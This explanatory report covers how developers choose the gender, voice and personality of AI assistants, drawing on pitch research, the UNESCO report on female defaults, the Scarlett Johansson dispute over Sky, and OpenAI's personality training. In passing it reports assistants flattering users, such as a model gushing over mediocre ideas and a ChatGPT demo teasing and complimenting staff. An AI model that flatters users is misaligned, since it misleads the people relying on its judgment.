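# How developers choose the gender and personality of an AI assistant's voice

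## What does a developer choose when it gives an assistant a voice?

A voice assistant is software that people talk to and that answers in speech. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa made voice assistants familiar in the 2010s, and the developers of large language models, the systems that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since given their models voices too. Each voice has an accent, an apparent age, a personality and, to most listeners, a gender. The company chooses all of these traits or lets a business that builds on its product choose them.

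Many people hear the voices developers choose. When OpenAI launched its current voice models in July 2026, it reported in *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT "using features like Voice and Dictation". Dictation only turns speech into text, so the number who hear ChatGPT answer aloud must be smaller, but OpenAI did not give a separate figure for them.

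### The layers of choice

A developer makes several separate decisions when it gives an assistant a voice, and it can often change one without changing the others.

The most basic choice is the sound itself. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, describes three ways to get a voice: use a built-in one, make a custom one from a recording of a person, or type a description and let the software generate one. In a typed description, a developer can now specify gendered presentation (the features of a voice, name and script that lead listeners to hear an assistant as male, female or neither) in two words. One sample description asks for a "feminine voice" of about thirty with a warm timbre and medium pitch. Another asks for a "masculine presentation" and a perceived age of 50 to 60.

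A developer also chooses pitch and prosody. Pitch, or fundamental frequency, is how fast the vocal folds or their synthetic equivalent vibrate, measured in hertz. Prosody is the melody, rhythm, speed and emphasis of speech, as opposed to its words. Both depend partly on the voice and partly on the performance. In OpenAI's guide, the same bright, high-pitched female voice plays a squeaky forest sprite in one example and a horror narrator with a low, breathy whisper in the next.

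The sprite and the narrator differ in persona, the stable character an assistant is designed to show. The developer writes the persona into the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. OpenAI's starter template describes a calm, friendly assistant who speaks warmly at an unhurried pace and is "not overly cheerful".

Training shapes how a model behaves with or without instructions in the prompt. Limits on romance and sexual talk come largely from this training. OpenAI trained its GPT-Live models to respond safely and runs a separate check that can interrupt them mid-speech. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists sexual content and emotional reliance among the risks the company worked on. A business customer writes its persona on top of both the training and the check.

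Finally, the developer chooses a default voice, which users hear unless they pick another, and the alternatives to offer. ChatGPT has nine predefined voices. Businesses have had a wider range of accents and dialects since September 2026, with custom voices on request, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026). Earlier assistants offered less choice. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a 2019 count in which around 70% of assistants offered only a female voice.

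### Three ways to produce a voice

How many of these layers a developer can get at depends on the machinery, which has gone through three generations.

The oldest design is a cascade of three models. One transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a text-to-speech model reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. Transcription loses a sigh or a shaky voice, and *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by the OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026), lists the loss of tone and pacing among the design's faults. But few other designs give developers as much control, because they can replace a female voice with a male one without changing the words of the reply.

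A text-to-speech voice conveys some personality of its own. Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, recorded four people, an introvert and an extrovert of each sex, and made a synthetic voice from each recording with identical software settings. The 388 participants could tell the extrovert from the introvert in the female pair, but not consistently in the male pair. Each condition had only one voice, so an accent or quirk in one recording could explain the difference between the pairs. Even so, a developer who picks a voice from a list may also be picking part of the assistant's personality.

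The next generation used a single model that takes in and produces audio, as in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. It generates the tone along with the words, so the developer has to ask for tone in the prompt. In a guide for these models, OpenAI gives personality, tone and pacing their own headings, and warns that the playback-speed setting won't change the speaking style. These models still worked in turns. A small separate program, the turn detector, used silence to estimate when the user had finished, and the model could start only after that.

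GPT-Live dropped the detector from the audio path. It is full-duplex, meaning that it listens and speaks at the same time, which *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* compares to a telephone call rather than a walkie-talkie. Many times a second, the model selects an action, such as talking, waiting, interrupting, or producing a backchannel, a small sound like "mhmm" or "yeah" that people make while someone else is speaking. It passes harder questions to a text model in the background while it keeps the conversation going. The French laboratory Kyutai released a full-duplex speech model, Moshi, in 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-Live.

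This change affects persona the most. In a cascade, the assistant murmurs "mhmm" only if a programmer has written code for it, whereas in a full-duplex model the murmur is part of the model's behavior, which training and prompting both shape.

An open model from the chip company Nvidia shows the part that training plays. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaPlex*, started from Moshi and gave it a two-part prompt, in which a short speech sample sets the voice and a written passage sets the role. For the public release, they added 7,303 real conversations to the training data, partly to get more natural backchannels. The model's backchannel frequency on a standard test rose from 0.025 to 0.042. They changed the synthetic training voices at the same time, so the added conversations may not explain the whole increase.

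OpenAI covers the prompting half in its guide, which tells developers to write a "backchannel policy". The sample policies range from no backchannels to "very frequent" ones. An encouraging fitness coach should aim for eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute. A fractions tutor should listen mostly in silence and keep its listening sounds neutral about whether the answer is correct. This neutrality matters because a warm "mm-hm" at the wrong moment suggests to a learner that a wrong answer is right.

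Developers give up some control in exchange. GPT-Live has no text-only output, so developers can't pair it with a separate text-to-speech voice, according to documentation from the voice-software company LiveKit. OpenAI warns that instructions don't give precise control over when the model stops talking, and advises developers to listen to how their chosen voice and instructions work together. With a cascade, a colleague could read and approve the script, but a giggle that GPT-Live produces as it speaks may not appear in a transcript.

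### How listeners hear gender

Pitch is the strongest single cue to a voice's gender. Men speak at about 120 Hz on average and women at about 200 Hz, according to Cartei, Cowles and Reby (2012), in *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*. In their recordings of British students reading single words, the men averaged 108 Hz and the women 202 Hz, with one standard deviation either side spanning roughly 94 to 121 Hz for men and 180 to 225 Hz for women. Other samples are more spread out. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers*, a study of smokers' voices, found averages of 123 Hz for men, 189 Hz for women and 157 Hz for non-binary speakers, whose pitch varied very widely. Commercial synthetic voices are close to the human averages. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*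 (2026) measured ordinary informative voices from ElevenLabs and found means of 111 Hz for male voices and 211 Hz for female voices.

The second cue is resonance. The throat and mouth behave roughly like a tube closed at one end, which amplifies certain frequencies, called formants, at even intervals. The interval equals the speed of sound divided by twice the length of the tube. A typical male vocal tract of 18 cm gives about 970 Hz between formants, and a typical female one of 15 cm gives about 1,170 Hz. Cartei and colleagues measured 1,022 Hz in male students and 1,182 Hz in female students. Wider spacing makes a voice sound lighter at any given pitch.

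Changing a voice's pitch is an unreliable way to change its perceived gender, partly because resonance also matters. In the experiments behind *Designing Robot Identity* (2024), ratings of femininity rose across three pitch bands (116–128 Hz, 128–143 Hz and 143–164 Hz), but only one of the synthetic voices, Kendra, differed significantly in perceived gender when the researchers shifted its pitch. In *Voice gender diversity*, Rosi and McGettigan (2025) reviewed 45 studies and ranked pitch as the most important cue, with formants (resonant frequencies) close behind. They also cite an experiment with deliberately ambiguous synthetic voices in which formants mattered most, which makes sense because listeners have to rely on other cues when the pitch is in the middle.

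Speaking style plays a smaller and less settled part in how listeners judge gender. Rosi and McGettigan report mixed findings on breathiness and a fairly small role for the melody of speech. But *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) found that giving a male voice a feminine speaking style made 35 listeners less sure of the speaker's gender. When men in Cartei's study were asked to sound as feminine as possible, they raised their pitch from 108 to 152 Hz and widened their formant spacing. Some of what listeners take for gender is convention, which software can learn from recordings as readily as any other pattern in speech.

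It therefore takes more than setting the pitch to 155 Hz to create a gender-ambiguous voice, one designed so that listeners do not agree on whether it is male or female. Whether a voice sounds ambiguous also depends on the listener. Some studies in the review found that transgender and non-binary listeners judge voices differently from other listeners, and some found no difference.

### Do people treat a talking machine as a person?

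All this effort assumes that users respond to a voice somewhat as they would to a person speaking. The assumption goes back to Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University, who argued from 1994 onwards that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they know full well that a computer is a machine. This idea is called "computers are social actors". It was applied to gender early on. Stanford News quoted Nass as saying that people perceived female computer voices as more nurturing than male ones, and as less effective evaluators.

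The founding experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught each participant 20 facts, gave a test, and then praised its own teaching. Some participants rated the computer on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. Ratings were higher on the same machine, as politeness would predict, at 5.6 against 4.5 on the researchers' index, with ten people in each group.

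That result has not held up. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and got 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. This may be right, but to make earlier replications fit, Heyselaar counts Alexa as novel and a text chatbot from 2003 as familiar, though very few people had used a chatbot in 2003. Heyselaar also concedes that participants today may assume that all computers share data, in which case they may have been polite to both machines. The experiment also deliberately left out voices, names and the word "I", so it tests the theory where social cues are weakest.

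People respond modestly when designers add human-like cues. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025) pooled 142 papers on text chatbots, with 41,642 participants, and found that human-like features improved users' responses by about a third of a standard deviation (g = 0.36). Knowing what they are talking to also seems to affect how people respond. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people do a getting-acquainted exercise by text. The AI's replies created more closeness than human replies only when the AI's replies were labeled as human. This fits poorly with the idea that people respond socially to a chatbot regardless of what they know about it.

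So social cues do seem to shift people's responses somewhat, but the strong version of the theory, in which everyone responds automatically and always will, looks wrong. Neither claim has been tested much on assistants like today's. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the original experiments had each person use a simple machine once, while current chatbots adapt to a user over many conversations.

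### Trust, reliance, self-disclosure and compliance

Experiments on assistants' voices measure at least four different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Trust is a user's belief that the assistant is competent and well-meaning, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is acting on what the assistant says, whether or not it is right. Self-disclosure is telling the assistant personal facts, thoughts or feelings. Compliance is doing what the assistant asks or recommends.

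Suppose a man tells his phone's assistant late one night that he has been drinking too much. The assistant suggests that he call his doctor, but he doesn't. When it says that the pharmacy is open until midnight, he drives there without checking the hours. In a survey the next day, he rates the assistant's trustworthiness two out of seven. He has disclosed something personal to the assistant and relied on its information, but he has not complied with its suggestion, and he reports little trust in it.

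Pooled data show the same difference between how people rate an agent and how they behave toward it. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared artificial agents with human partners who performed equally well. People rated the agents as less competent and less likeable, but relied on them and confided in them about as much as they did with humans. Higher likeability ratings for one voice are therefore weak evidence that people will tell that voice more or follow its recommendations.

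## Why did early assistants sound female, and what do they offer now?

Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant launched in the United States between 2011 and 2016, all with a female voice. *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias*, an audit by the US think tank Brookings, found that three of them still had a female default in American English in 2020. By then, Google Assistant no longer gave every new user the same voice.

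Assistants did not sound female in every country. In 2019 Siri used a male voice in Arabic, British English, Dutch and French, according to TechCentral. Brookings counted 34 language settings in which Siri had both a male and a female voice, and about 27 of them defaulted to the female one. Google Assistant had only a male voice in Italian and Korean until September 2019. These exceptions help test the companies' explanations, because a reason meant to apply to listeners or speech software in general should also apply in Britain and South Korea.

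Among early assistants, only Siri let users switch to a male voice at first, as 9to5Google noted. Google added a male voice in American English, "Voice II", in October 2017, and Android Police (2017) found it about as robotic as the original female voice. Microsoft added a male voice to Cortana in 2020 but kept the female voice as the default.

### The reasons the companies gave

Microsoft and Amazon both cited their own research to explain their assistants' female voices. A Microsoft spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that a female voice was "the stronger choice" for a "helpful, supportive, trustworthy assistant", as Blakemore (2024) recounts in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* Microsoft had also named its assistant, Cortana, after a female AI character in its *Halo* video games. Pulse's *A UN study suggested it's sexist for voice assistants*, a reprint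 of a Business Insider article, reports that Daniel Rausch, who ran Amazon's smart-home division, said in 2018 that the company's research had found a woman's voice "more 'sympathetic' and better received". In an email quoted in DW's *Sexy Siri, you made a fool of everyone* (2019), Amazon said that it had wanted a pleasant voice for people's living rooms and that female voices had come across as friendlier in countless tests.

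None of these statements includes how many people the companies tested, which male voices lost, or by how much. A 52 percent majority for the female voice would have led to the same default as a 90 percent majority. A fair test also needs male and female voices of equal quality. Google's staff thought the synthetic male voices of the time were worse. If they were right, Amazon's listeners may have rejected the male voices for their poor quality rather than their gender.

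Independent research gives some support to the claim that people prefer female voices. 9to5Google cites an Indiana University study in which both men and women preferred a female voice and found it warm, and Blakemore cites a 2020 survey in which most men and most women wanted a female voice on their smart speaker. But the preference seems to depend on the task. 9to5Google also describes a Stanford study in which people preferred a male voice for learning about computers and a female voice for hearing about love and relationships, though neither topic covers routine assistant tasks such as setting a timer.

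Studies also conflict on how a listener's gender affects which voice they prefer. Sandra Calvert, a psychologist at Georgetown University, told DW about a study in which women preferred female voices while men were more flexible. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, cited research in which people generally preferred the voice of the opposite sex. Amazon may well have reported its own tests accurately, but research hasn't established that female voices are generally better received.

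Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, told DW that the supposed scientific reasons for female voices do not stand up to scrutiny and that it "all boils down to stereotypes and sexism". If she means that nobody really preferred female voices, that goes too far, because people can sincerely prefer a female voice for an assistant when they are used to women doing assistants' work. In that case, the companies measured a stereotype correctly and then built it into the product.

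Google gave a technical reason. Brant Ward, a product manager for Google Assistant, told Business Insider in 2019 that the company had wanted a male voice from the start but was advised at the time that text-to-speech worked better with a female one. He said that developers had gradually tuned such systems to female voices, and that higher-pitched voices were easier to understand because early systems had a limited frequency response. Adapt Worldwide, a translation company, writes on its blog that Google had trained the system only on female data, which is more than Ward is quoted as saying.

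The timing fits Ward's account, since Google's male voice arrived just as the company was moving the Assistant to WaveNet, a DeepMind system that generates the sound wave itself instead of joining pieces of recorded speech. The account fits less well with the fact that Apple already offered male voices and Google itself had launched in Italian and Korean with only male voices. The point about pitch is also doubtful. Traditional telephone lines carried almost nothing below 300 Hz, which cuts out the fundamental frequency of both men's and women's voices, yet callers understood both. Google's older software may have handled American male voices badly in 2016, but that would have been a weakness of one system, not a general limit on speech technology.

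Apple gave no reason. When Business Insider asked why Siri had launched with a female voice, the company had nothing to add.

### UNESCO's "I'd Blush if I Could"

In May 2019, UNESCO published the best-known criticism of female defaults, *I'd Blush if I Could*, with the German government and EQUALS, a coalition that promotes women's participation in technology. The title is the reply Siri used to give when a user called it a bitch. Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that" by April 2019, but *I'd Blush if I Could* maintains that Siri's submissiveness in the face of abuse had not changed since 2011.

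Other assistants gave similar replies. In 2017 Leah Fessler, a journalist at Quartz, tested all four assistants with insults and sexual remarks. Alexa answered the same insult with "Well, thanks for the feedback", and Google Assistant apologized for not understanding. UNESCO called such replies "deflecting, lacklustre or apologetic".

UNESCO argues that millions of people are getting used to giving orders to a female voice that obeys politely, however rudely they speak. It says they learn from this that women are docile helpers who are available at the touch of a button and tolerate poor treatment. Saniye Gülser Corat, then UNESCO's director for gender equality, said that the assistants' "hardwired subservience" affects how people speak to female voices and models how women respond to requests.

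The agency traced the problem to the people who build the assistants. Women made up 12 percent of AI researchers and 6 percent of software developers, according to UN News' *Are robots sexist?* This imbalance explains the scripts better than the voices. If Amazon's listeners did find female voices friendlier, a team with equal numbers of men and women could have run the same tests and picked the same voice. But a listener test is unlikely to have required Siri to say it would blush. People wrote and approved that line, and a team with more women might well have cut it.

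The harm is harder to establish, because staffing figures don't show whether a man who barks orders at Alexa becomes ruder to the women he works with. To find out, researchers would have to follow users over time, or compare people who happened to get a female voice with those who happened to get a male one.

UNESCO recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default and program them to discourage gendered insults. It also urged companies to adopt gender-neutral voices, citing Stephen Hawking's robotic voice as an example. That example is odd because the voice sounds male, and the engineer Dennis Klatt based it on his own.

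Daily Sabah (2019) reported that Apple, Amazon and Microsoft were not immediately available for comment when the report came out. Google gave its technical explanation four months later. The companies had already begun to change the scripts. When Brookings repeated Fessler's test in July 2020, Siri answered the insult with "I won't respond to that", Google Assistant with "Please don't talk to me that way", and Alexa with a dismissive noise. Alexa and Google Assistant still thanked users who called them pretty.

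All four assistants also denied having a gender. In 2020, Alexa answered "I'm not a woman, I'm an AI" in a female voice, the only one available for all its functions. Companies rewrote scripts within months but were slower to change the default voice.

### Random, unlabeled and ambiguous voices

Google replaced the fixed default voice with a randomly assigned one. In *New voices for your Google Assistant in nine countries*, Ward (2019) announced that new users in those countries would have a 50/50 chance of hearing either of two voices, "red" or "orange". In Italy and South Korea, where every user had previously heard a male voice, this meant more people heard a female one. Random assignment also created the comparison groups needed to test UNESCO's claim.

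Google labeled the voices with colors to avoid the words "male" and "female". Its *Creating an inclusive virtual voice assistant* explains that the labels were meant to match an assistant that describes itself as gender neutral. Listeners still heard a gender, because a voice without a gender label still has the pitch and resonance of a woman or a man. The reviewer in Android Central's *Hear the rainbow*, for example, calls the red voice "she" and associates it with lipstick and candy apples.

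Apple instead made people choose. From iOS 14.5, which reached testers in March 2021, anyone setting up Siri in American English had to pick from two male and two female voices. No voice was preselected, and countries with a male default lost it too, according to TechRadar's *iOS 14.5 gets rid of Siri's default voice*. An article in The Conversation about how meaningful the change was cited the sociologists Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy, who argue that companies designed these assistants to do "wifework", the household duties that traditionally fell to wives. On this view, part of the problem is the work the assistants are designed to do, which a new voice does not change.

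Others tried to create voices that are neither male nor female. Q, a demonstration voice from 2019, came from recordings of people who identify as neither. Its average pitch is between 154 and 157 Hz, about midway between typical male and female voices. Its makers presented it as a challenge to the big technology companies. In 2022 Apple added a voice known as Quinn to American English Siri. A member of the LGBTQ+ community recorded it, and its pitch averages about 152 Hz. Apple offers Quinn as an option rather than the default.

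*How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which listeners tended to hear Quinn as female rather than neutral. The researchers showed 73 native Chinese speakers who also knew English a video of a laptop on a desk with Quinn speaking. One group saw a landscape painting beside the laptop, another saw a portrait of a woman, and a third saw a portrait of a man. The listeners then rated the voice's gender on a scale that the researchers converted to run from −2 (male) to 2 (female).

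| Picture beside the laptop | Listeners | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape | 24 | 0.00 |
| Portrait of a man | 23 | 0.52 |
| Portrait of a woman | 26 | 1.04 |

The woman's portrait made a statistically significant difference compared with the landscape, and the man's portrait did not. The average for all 73 people was 0.53, which leans female only because of the groups that saw a portrait. Among people who saw the landscape, 46 percent heard a woman, 38 percent a man and 17 percent something neutral. Quinn was therefore ambiguous in the sense that listeners in that group disagreed about its gender, but most of them did not hear it as neutral.

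Mooshammer and Etzrodt had found something similar with a synthetic German voice, which only a fifth of listeners placed at the midpoint between male and female. A voice can therefore be rated neutral on average even when most listeners hear a gender, because they disagree about which one.

The portrait result is weaker evidence because each group was small and saw only one picture, so something particular to the woman's portrait could have produced the effect. The researchers suggest that years of female assistants may have taught people to expect a woman, which would explain why the man's portrait didn't shift ratings the other way. The experiment is also relevant to Amazon's old explanation. People who heard Quinn as more female did not like it noticeably more (the correlation was 0.09), although everyone listened to the same recording. Other experiments have tested whether people trust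 ambiguous voices.

### What the main assistants offer at the end of 2026

OpenAI describes ChatGPT's nine main voices by temperament, without mentioning gender. Arbor is "easygoing and versatile", Vale is "bright and inquisitive", and Cove is "composed and direct". In the phone app, people choose a voice before their first conversation, so there is no default like those of early assistants. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* doesn't include this choice in its steps for the website, which suggests that people who start there hear a voice OpenAI has picked.

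The recording and the model determine how male or female each voice sounds. Users find out by listening, though the name sometimes gives a hint. OpenAI has added two voices for each of seven languages or regional varieties. One of the Japanese voices is called Himari, a popular girl's name, and an extra English voice is called Bubbie, a Yiddish word for grandmother.

Amazon openly labels Alexa's voices by gender. Alexa+, the current version, has four masculine and four feminine voices, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now lets you customize its personality*. Users change the voice by asking or in the app's settings, so a new device evidently starts with one that Amazon has chosen. Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses* lists the updated version of the original voice as "Feminine 2, relaxed" but does not specify whether new Alexa+ users still hear it first.

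Personality is a separate setting from voice on Alexa+. Besides the original persona, Amazon offers four styles (Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy), each based on expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humor. Sweet is warm and encouraging, while Sassy is sarcastic and sometimes uses censored profanity. Amazon blocks Sassy when its children's mode is on and requires extra security checks before an adult can activate it. Any style works with any voice, so a user can choose a blunt female voice or a sweet male one. Amazon says the styles change Alexa's tone "without changing her capabilities", and it still calls the product "her" whichever of the eight voices a customer picks.

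Google rebuilt its voices for Gemini, the successor to Google Assistant. It had optimized the older voices for clear instructions, while the new ones were meant to sound "awesome", Fast Company Middle East reports. In *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds*, Pal (2026) reports that Google was testing controls for energy, warmth, formality and speaking speed in July 2026. These controls would let users adjust warmth without switching voices. They would also need default settings, and most of the arguments about default voices would apply to those too. It is unclear whether Google still assigns the first voice at random.

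It is similarly unclear whether the new Siri of 2026 still makes users pick a voice at setup. Microsoft has retired Cortana.

### Does a menu cancel out the default?

Voice menus affect only the people who open them, and neither Google nor Amazon appears to have published how many do. Android Central asserts that the red voice was the most widely used in Google Assistant because it was the default and featured in the advertisements, but gives no figures. Ward wrote that many people are surprised to find they don't always stick with the voice they have been using. This shows that some people switch when prompted, but not how many switch unprompted.

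The missing number, the share of users who never change the voice setting, affects how much the default matters. Suppose 80 percent of users never change it and the rest split evenly between a female and a male voice. A female default would then give 90 percent of all users the female voice, while random assignment would give it to 50 percent, even though the options and users' preferences are the same in both cases. If only 10 percent of users never changed the setting, a female default would give 55 percent the female voice, and there would be little reason to dispute the default.

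Apple removed the preset voice by making users choose one, but female voices could still be more common than male ones. The researchers who tested Quinn also asked their 73 participants whether voice assistants should have a gender. Nineteen percent said yes and preferred a female one, while 1 percent preferred a male one. The others had no preference, were unsure or wanted no gender. If undecided users split evenly between male and female voices and the rest followed their preference, more people would choose a female voice than a male one. People would then still give orders to female voices, as UNESCO feared, though they would have chosen those voices themselves.

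Many people never see a menu of voices. When a business builds a telephone agent on one of these models, the business picks the voice that callers hear.

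## Who in a company chooses the voice and the personality?

Companies rarely explain how they choose the voices they offer to businesses and users. The most complete public account comes from OpenAI, which published it in May 2024 while it was in talks with the actor Scarlett Johansson's team about a voice that she thought sounded like hers.

### How OpenAI cast its first voices

OpenAI began work on ChatGPT's voices in early 2023, according to its *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). The company drew up criteria with independent casting directors and producers. They looked for actors from diverse backgrounds or who could speak several languages. They wanted voices that were timeless, natural, easy to listen to, warm, engaging and charismatic, and an approachable voice that "inspires trust".

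The casting call of May 10, 2023 drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. Each actor recorded a script of ChatGPT answers on topics such as mindfulness, travel plans and the user's day. The casting team picked 14 actors, narrowed the list further and presented its favorites to OpenAI. An internal team reviewed these voices "from a product and research perspective" and chose the five that became Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. The actors flew to San Francisco to record in June and July, and the voices launched in ChatGPT on September 25.

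The outside casting team turned down more than 96 percent of the applicants before OpenAI's staff made their choice. This gave a lot of influence to the people who wrote the criteria and listened to the applicants first.

The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, names some of the people involved. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, said she "kept a tight tent" around the project. She made Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, the only decision-maker so that nobody else could interfere with the artistic choices of the casting office and a film director OpenAI had hired. Jang said Sam Altman, the chief executive, was on a world tour for much of the casting and had little to do with it. OpenAI's post credits "an internal team" and doesn't mention Murati. The two accounts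 are consistent if the team made a recommendation and Murati approved it, but that is a guess.

Jang played each actor a synthetic version of their own voice, so that they could hear how realistic it was, and offered them the choice to withdraw if it made them uncomfortable. OpenAI says it also explained the technology's risks to them and will pay them for as long as it uses their voices.

OpenAI doesn't list gender among its criteria, though it says the list covers only "some" of them. According to the Post, the casting flier specified nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45. It is hard to believe that nobody counted how many of the five voices sounded like women when choosing them for a worldwide product, but OpenAI has not explained how it arrived at the mix.

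OpenAI also doesn't report testing how the voices affected users. An experienced casting director can probably tell by ear whether a voice sounds trustworthy. But a voice that inspires trust will do so even when ChatGPT is wrong, so somebody has to run an experiment to learn whether it makes people more likely to believe a wrong answer. The "research perspective" may have included such experiments. Their absence from the post is only weak evidence that nobody ran one, because OpenAI wrote the post to show that it hadn't copied anyone, and a listener study wouldn't have helped with that. Amazon and Microsoft, by contrast, cited listener research for their female voices but said little about how they had cast them.

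What is known about Alexa's casting comes from the journalist Brad Stone's 2021 book *Amazon Unbound*. Stone reports that an outside voice studio supplied the candidates, a team under the Amazon executive Greg Hart spent months comparing recordings, and Jeff Bezos approved the winner. If Stone is right, Amazon and OpenAI both left the search to specialists and the final decision to a senior executive. Two cases are too few to show that this is normal practice in the industry.

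### The dispute over Sky

Johansson played an AI system that a lonely man falls in love with in the 2013 film *Her*. Many people who heard Sky thought of that film. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI, which added several of them to its post three days after publishing it. The Associated Press reported Altman's post and Johansson's statement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The casting team selects its 14 actors |
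| September 11, 2023 | Altman talks to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice; she declines a week later |
| September 25, 2023 | Sky and the other four voices launch |
| May 10, 2024 | Altman asks Johansson's team whether she would reconsider |
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI presents a new model, GPT-4o, and Altman posts the single word "her" |
| May 15, 2024 | OpenAI and Johansson's team begin talks about Sky |
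| May 19, 2024 | OpenAI pauses Sky |
| May 20, 2024 | Johansson publishes her statement |

In the Associated Press report *Scarlett Johansson says she’s ‘shocked, angered and in disbelief’* (Grantham-Philips, 2024), Johansson said Altman had told her that her voice would be "comforting to people" who were uneasy with the technology. When she heard the GPT-4o demonstration, she said, she could not believe he had pursued a voice so similar to hers that her closest friends couldn't tell the difference. She said OpenAI "reluctantly" took down the Sky voice only after her lawyers wrote to Altman to ask how the company had created it.

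Altman replied that the voice was not Johansson's and that OpenAI had never intended it to resemble hers. He said the company had cast the actor before contacting Johansson and had paused Sky out of respect for her. He apologized for not communicating better.

The casting records support Altman's account of the order of events. The Post's reporters interviewed casting directors and the Sky actor's agent, read documents and listened to recordings. OpenAI hired the actor months before Altman first approached Johansson, according to The Spokesman-Review. The agent said that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actor. The actor's natural voice sounded identical to Sky in brief recordings of her first voice test. This makes it very unlikely that OpenAI built the voice from the film's soundtrack, as some people online had suspected. OpenAI supplied the documents, so they may not be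 complete, but the agent and the casting directors were not OpenAI employees.

The records don't show why Altman went back to Johansson three days before the GPT-4o launch, or why he posted the name of her film. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that both would count against OpenAI, and that a jury would probably have to decide whether listeners could identify Sky as Johansson. Mitch Glazier, who heads the Recording Industry Association of America, thought Johansson might have a strong case. He compared it to Bette Midler's successful suit against Ford, which had hired an impersonator after Midler refused to lend her voice to its advertisements. The comparison is imperfect because the Sky actor spoke in her own voice.

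Whether two voices sound alike is also partly a matter of opinion. Jang, who had spent many hours listening to the Sky actor, thought the actor sounded nothing like Johansson, but acknowledged that both voices are breathy and husky. Someone who knows a voice that well will hear differences that a stranger misses. The actor said that the people who know her best had never compared her to Johansson, and that the backlash felt personal.

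Sky had also been in ChatGPT for more than seven months when Johansson heard the demonstration. By then the model behind the voice had changed to GPT-4o, which generated its own tone instead of reading out finished text. In one of OpenAI's demonstration videos, a female-voiced ChatGPT complimented an employee on "rocking an OpenAI hoodie", and in another it answered praise with "you're making me blush", which is close to the Siri reply that UNESCO had used as a title five years earlier. A husky voice may be much more likely to remind people of *Her* when it teases and admires the person it is talking to than when it reads out a recipe. If this is right, the casting files could not have settled how similar the two voices were in 2024, because the casting team had chosen only the sound.

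The dispute also suggests that the chain of command was less clear than Jang described. Murati may have had sole say over the five voices, but Altman tried twice to add a sixth, and OpenAI's own timeline confirms both attempts. The company has not said whether anyone on the voice project knew about the attempts or agreed to them.

### From scriptwriters to training teams

The assistants of the 2010s got their personalities largely from professional writers. Deborah Harrison was one of the first of several writers of Cortana's lines at Microsoft, and Amazon had a team for Alexa's personality. James Giangola, who worked on Google Assistant's persona, told The Atlantic in 2018 that the character was a young woman from Colorado who enjoyed kayaking and whose parents were a research librarian and a physics professor. A backstory like this helps writers and voice actors imagine the same person,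 but a female character fits badly with Google's later description of its assistant as gender neutral. All of this comes from interviews, which contain little about who had to approve a line before customers heard it.

OpenAI started in a similar way. Jang and the film director began developing ChatGPT's manner long before the auditions. They considered, for instance, how ChatGPT should reply to a user who asks, "Will you be my girlfriend?" Jang wanted it to set a clear boundary but still let the user down gently. The director's solution was for ChatGPT to be "a cheerleader not a participant" in romantic matters.

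A language model composes nearly all of its replies itself and will get the girlfriend question in thousands of wordings, so the staff can't polish each answer by hand and have to train a tendency into the model. OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, a 2026 job advertisement, describes this work. A team member notices a subtle failure, such as the model gushing over mediocre ideas, and turns it into a test that a grader can score. Human experts write examples of better replies and compare pairs of answers. The team uses these comparisons to build a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people would prefer, and uses it to train the main model toward replies that score well. Finally, the team checks with product groups such as ChatGPT's whether users notice an improvement.

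OpenAI defines personality broadly in the advertisement, to include asking useful questions and handling disagreement honestly. The goal is "a strong, tasteful default" that can adapt to different people. The team also studies users' behavior to learn which of the model's habits create "trust, satisfaction, continued use, and successful outcomes".

People may come back to an assistant because it solved their problem or because they have grown attached to it, and usage figures don't distinguish between the two. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimizing for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The personality team can keep that commitment if it finds a way to tell why people come back, but the advertisement doesn't explain how it would.

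Outsiders have little chance to check a company's working definition of "warm" or "too flattering", which is probably in its internal tests. Interconnects' *Character training*, a newsletter article on how companies shape a model's personality, estimates that the leading laboratories have at least ten internal tests for every public one.

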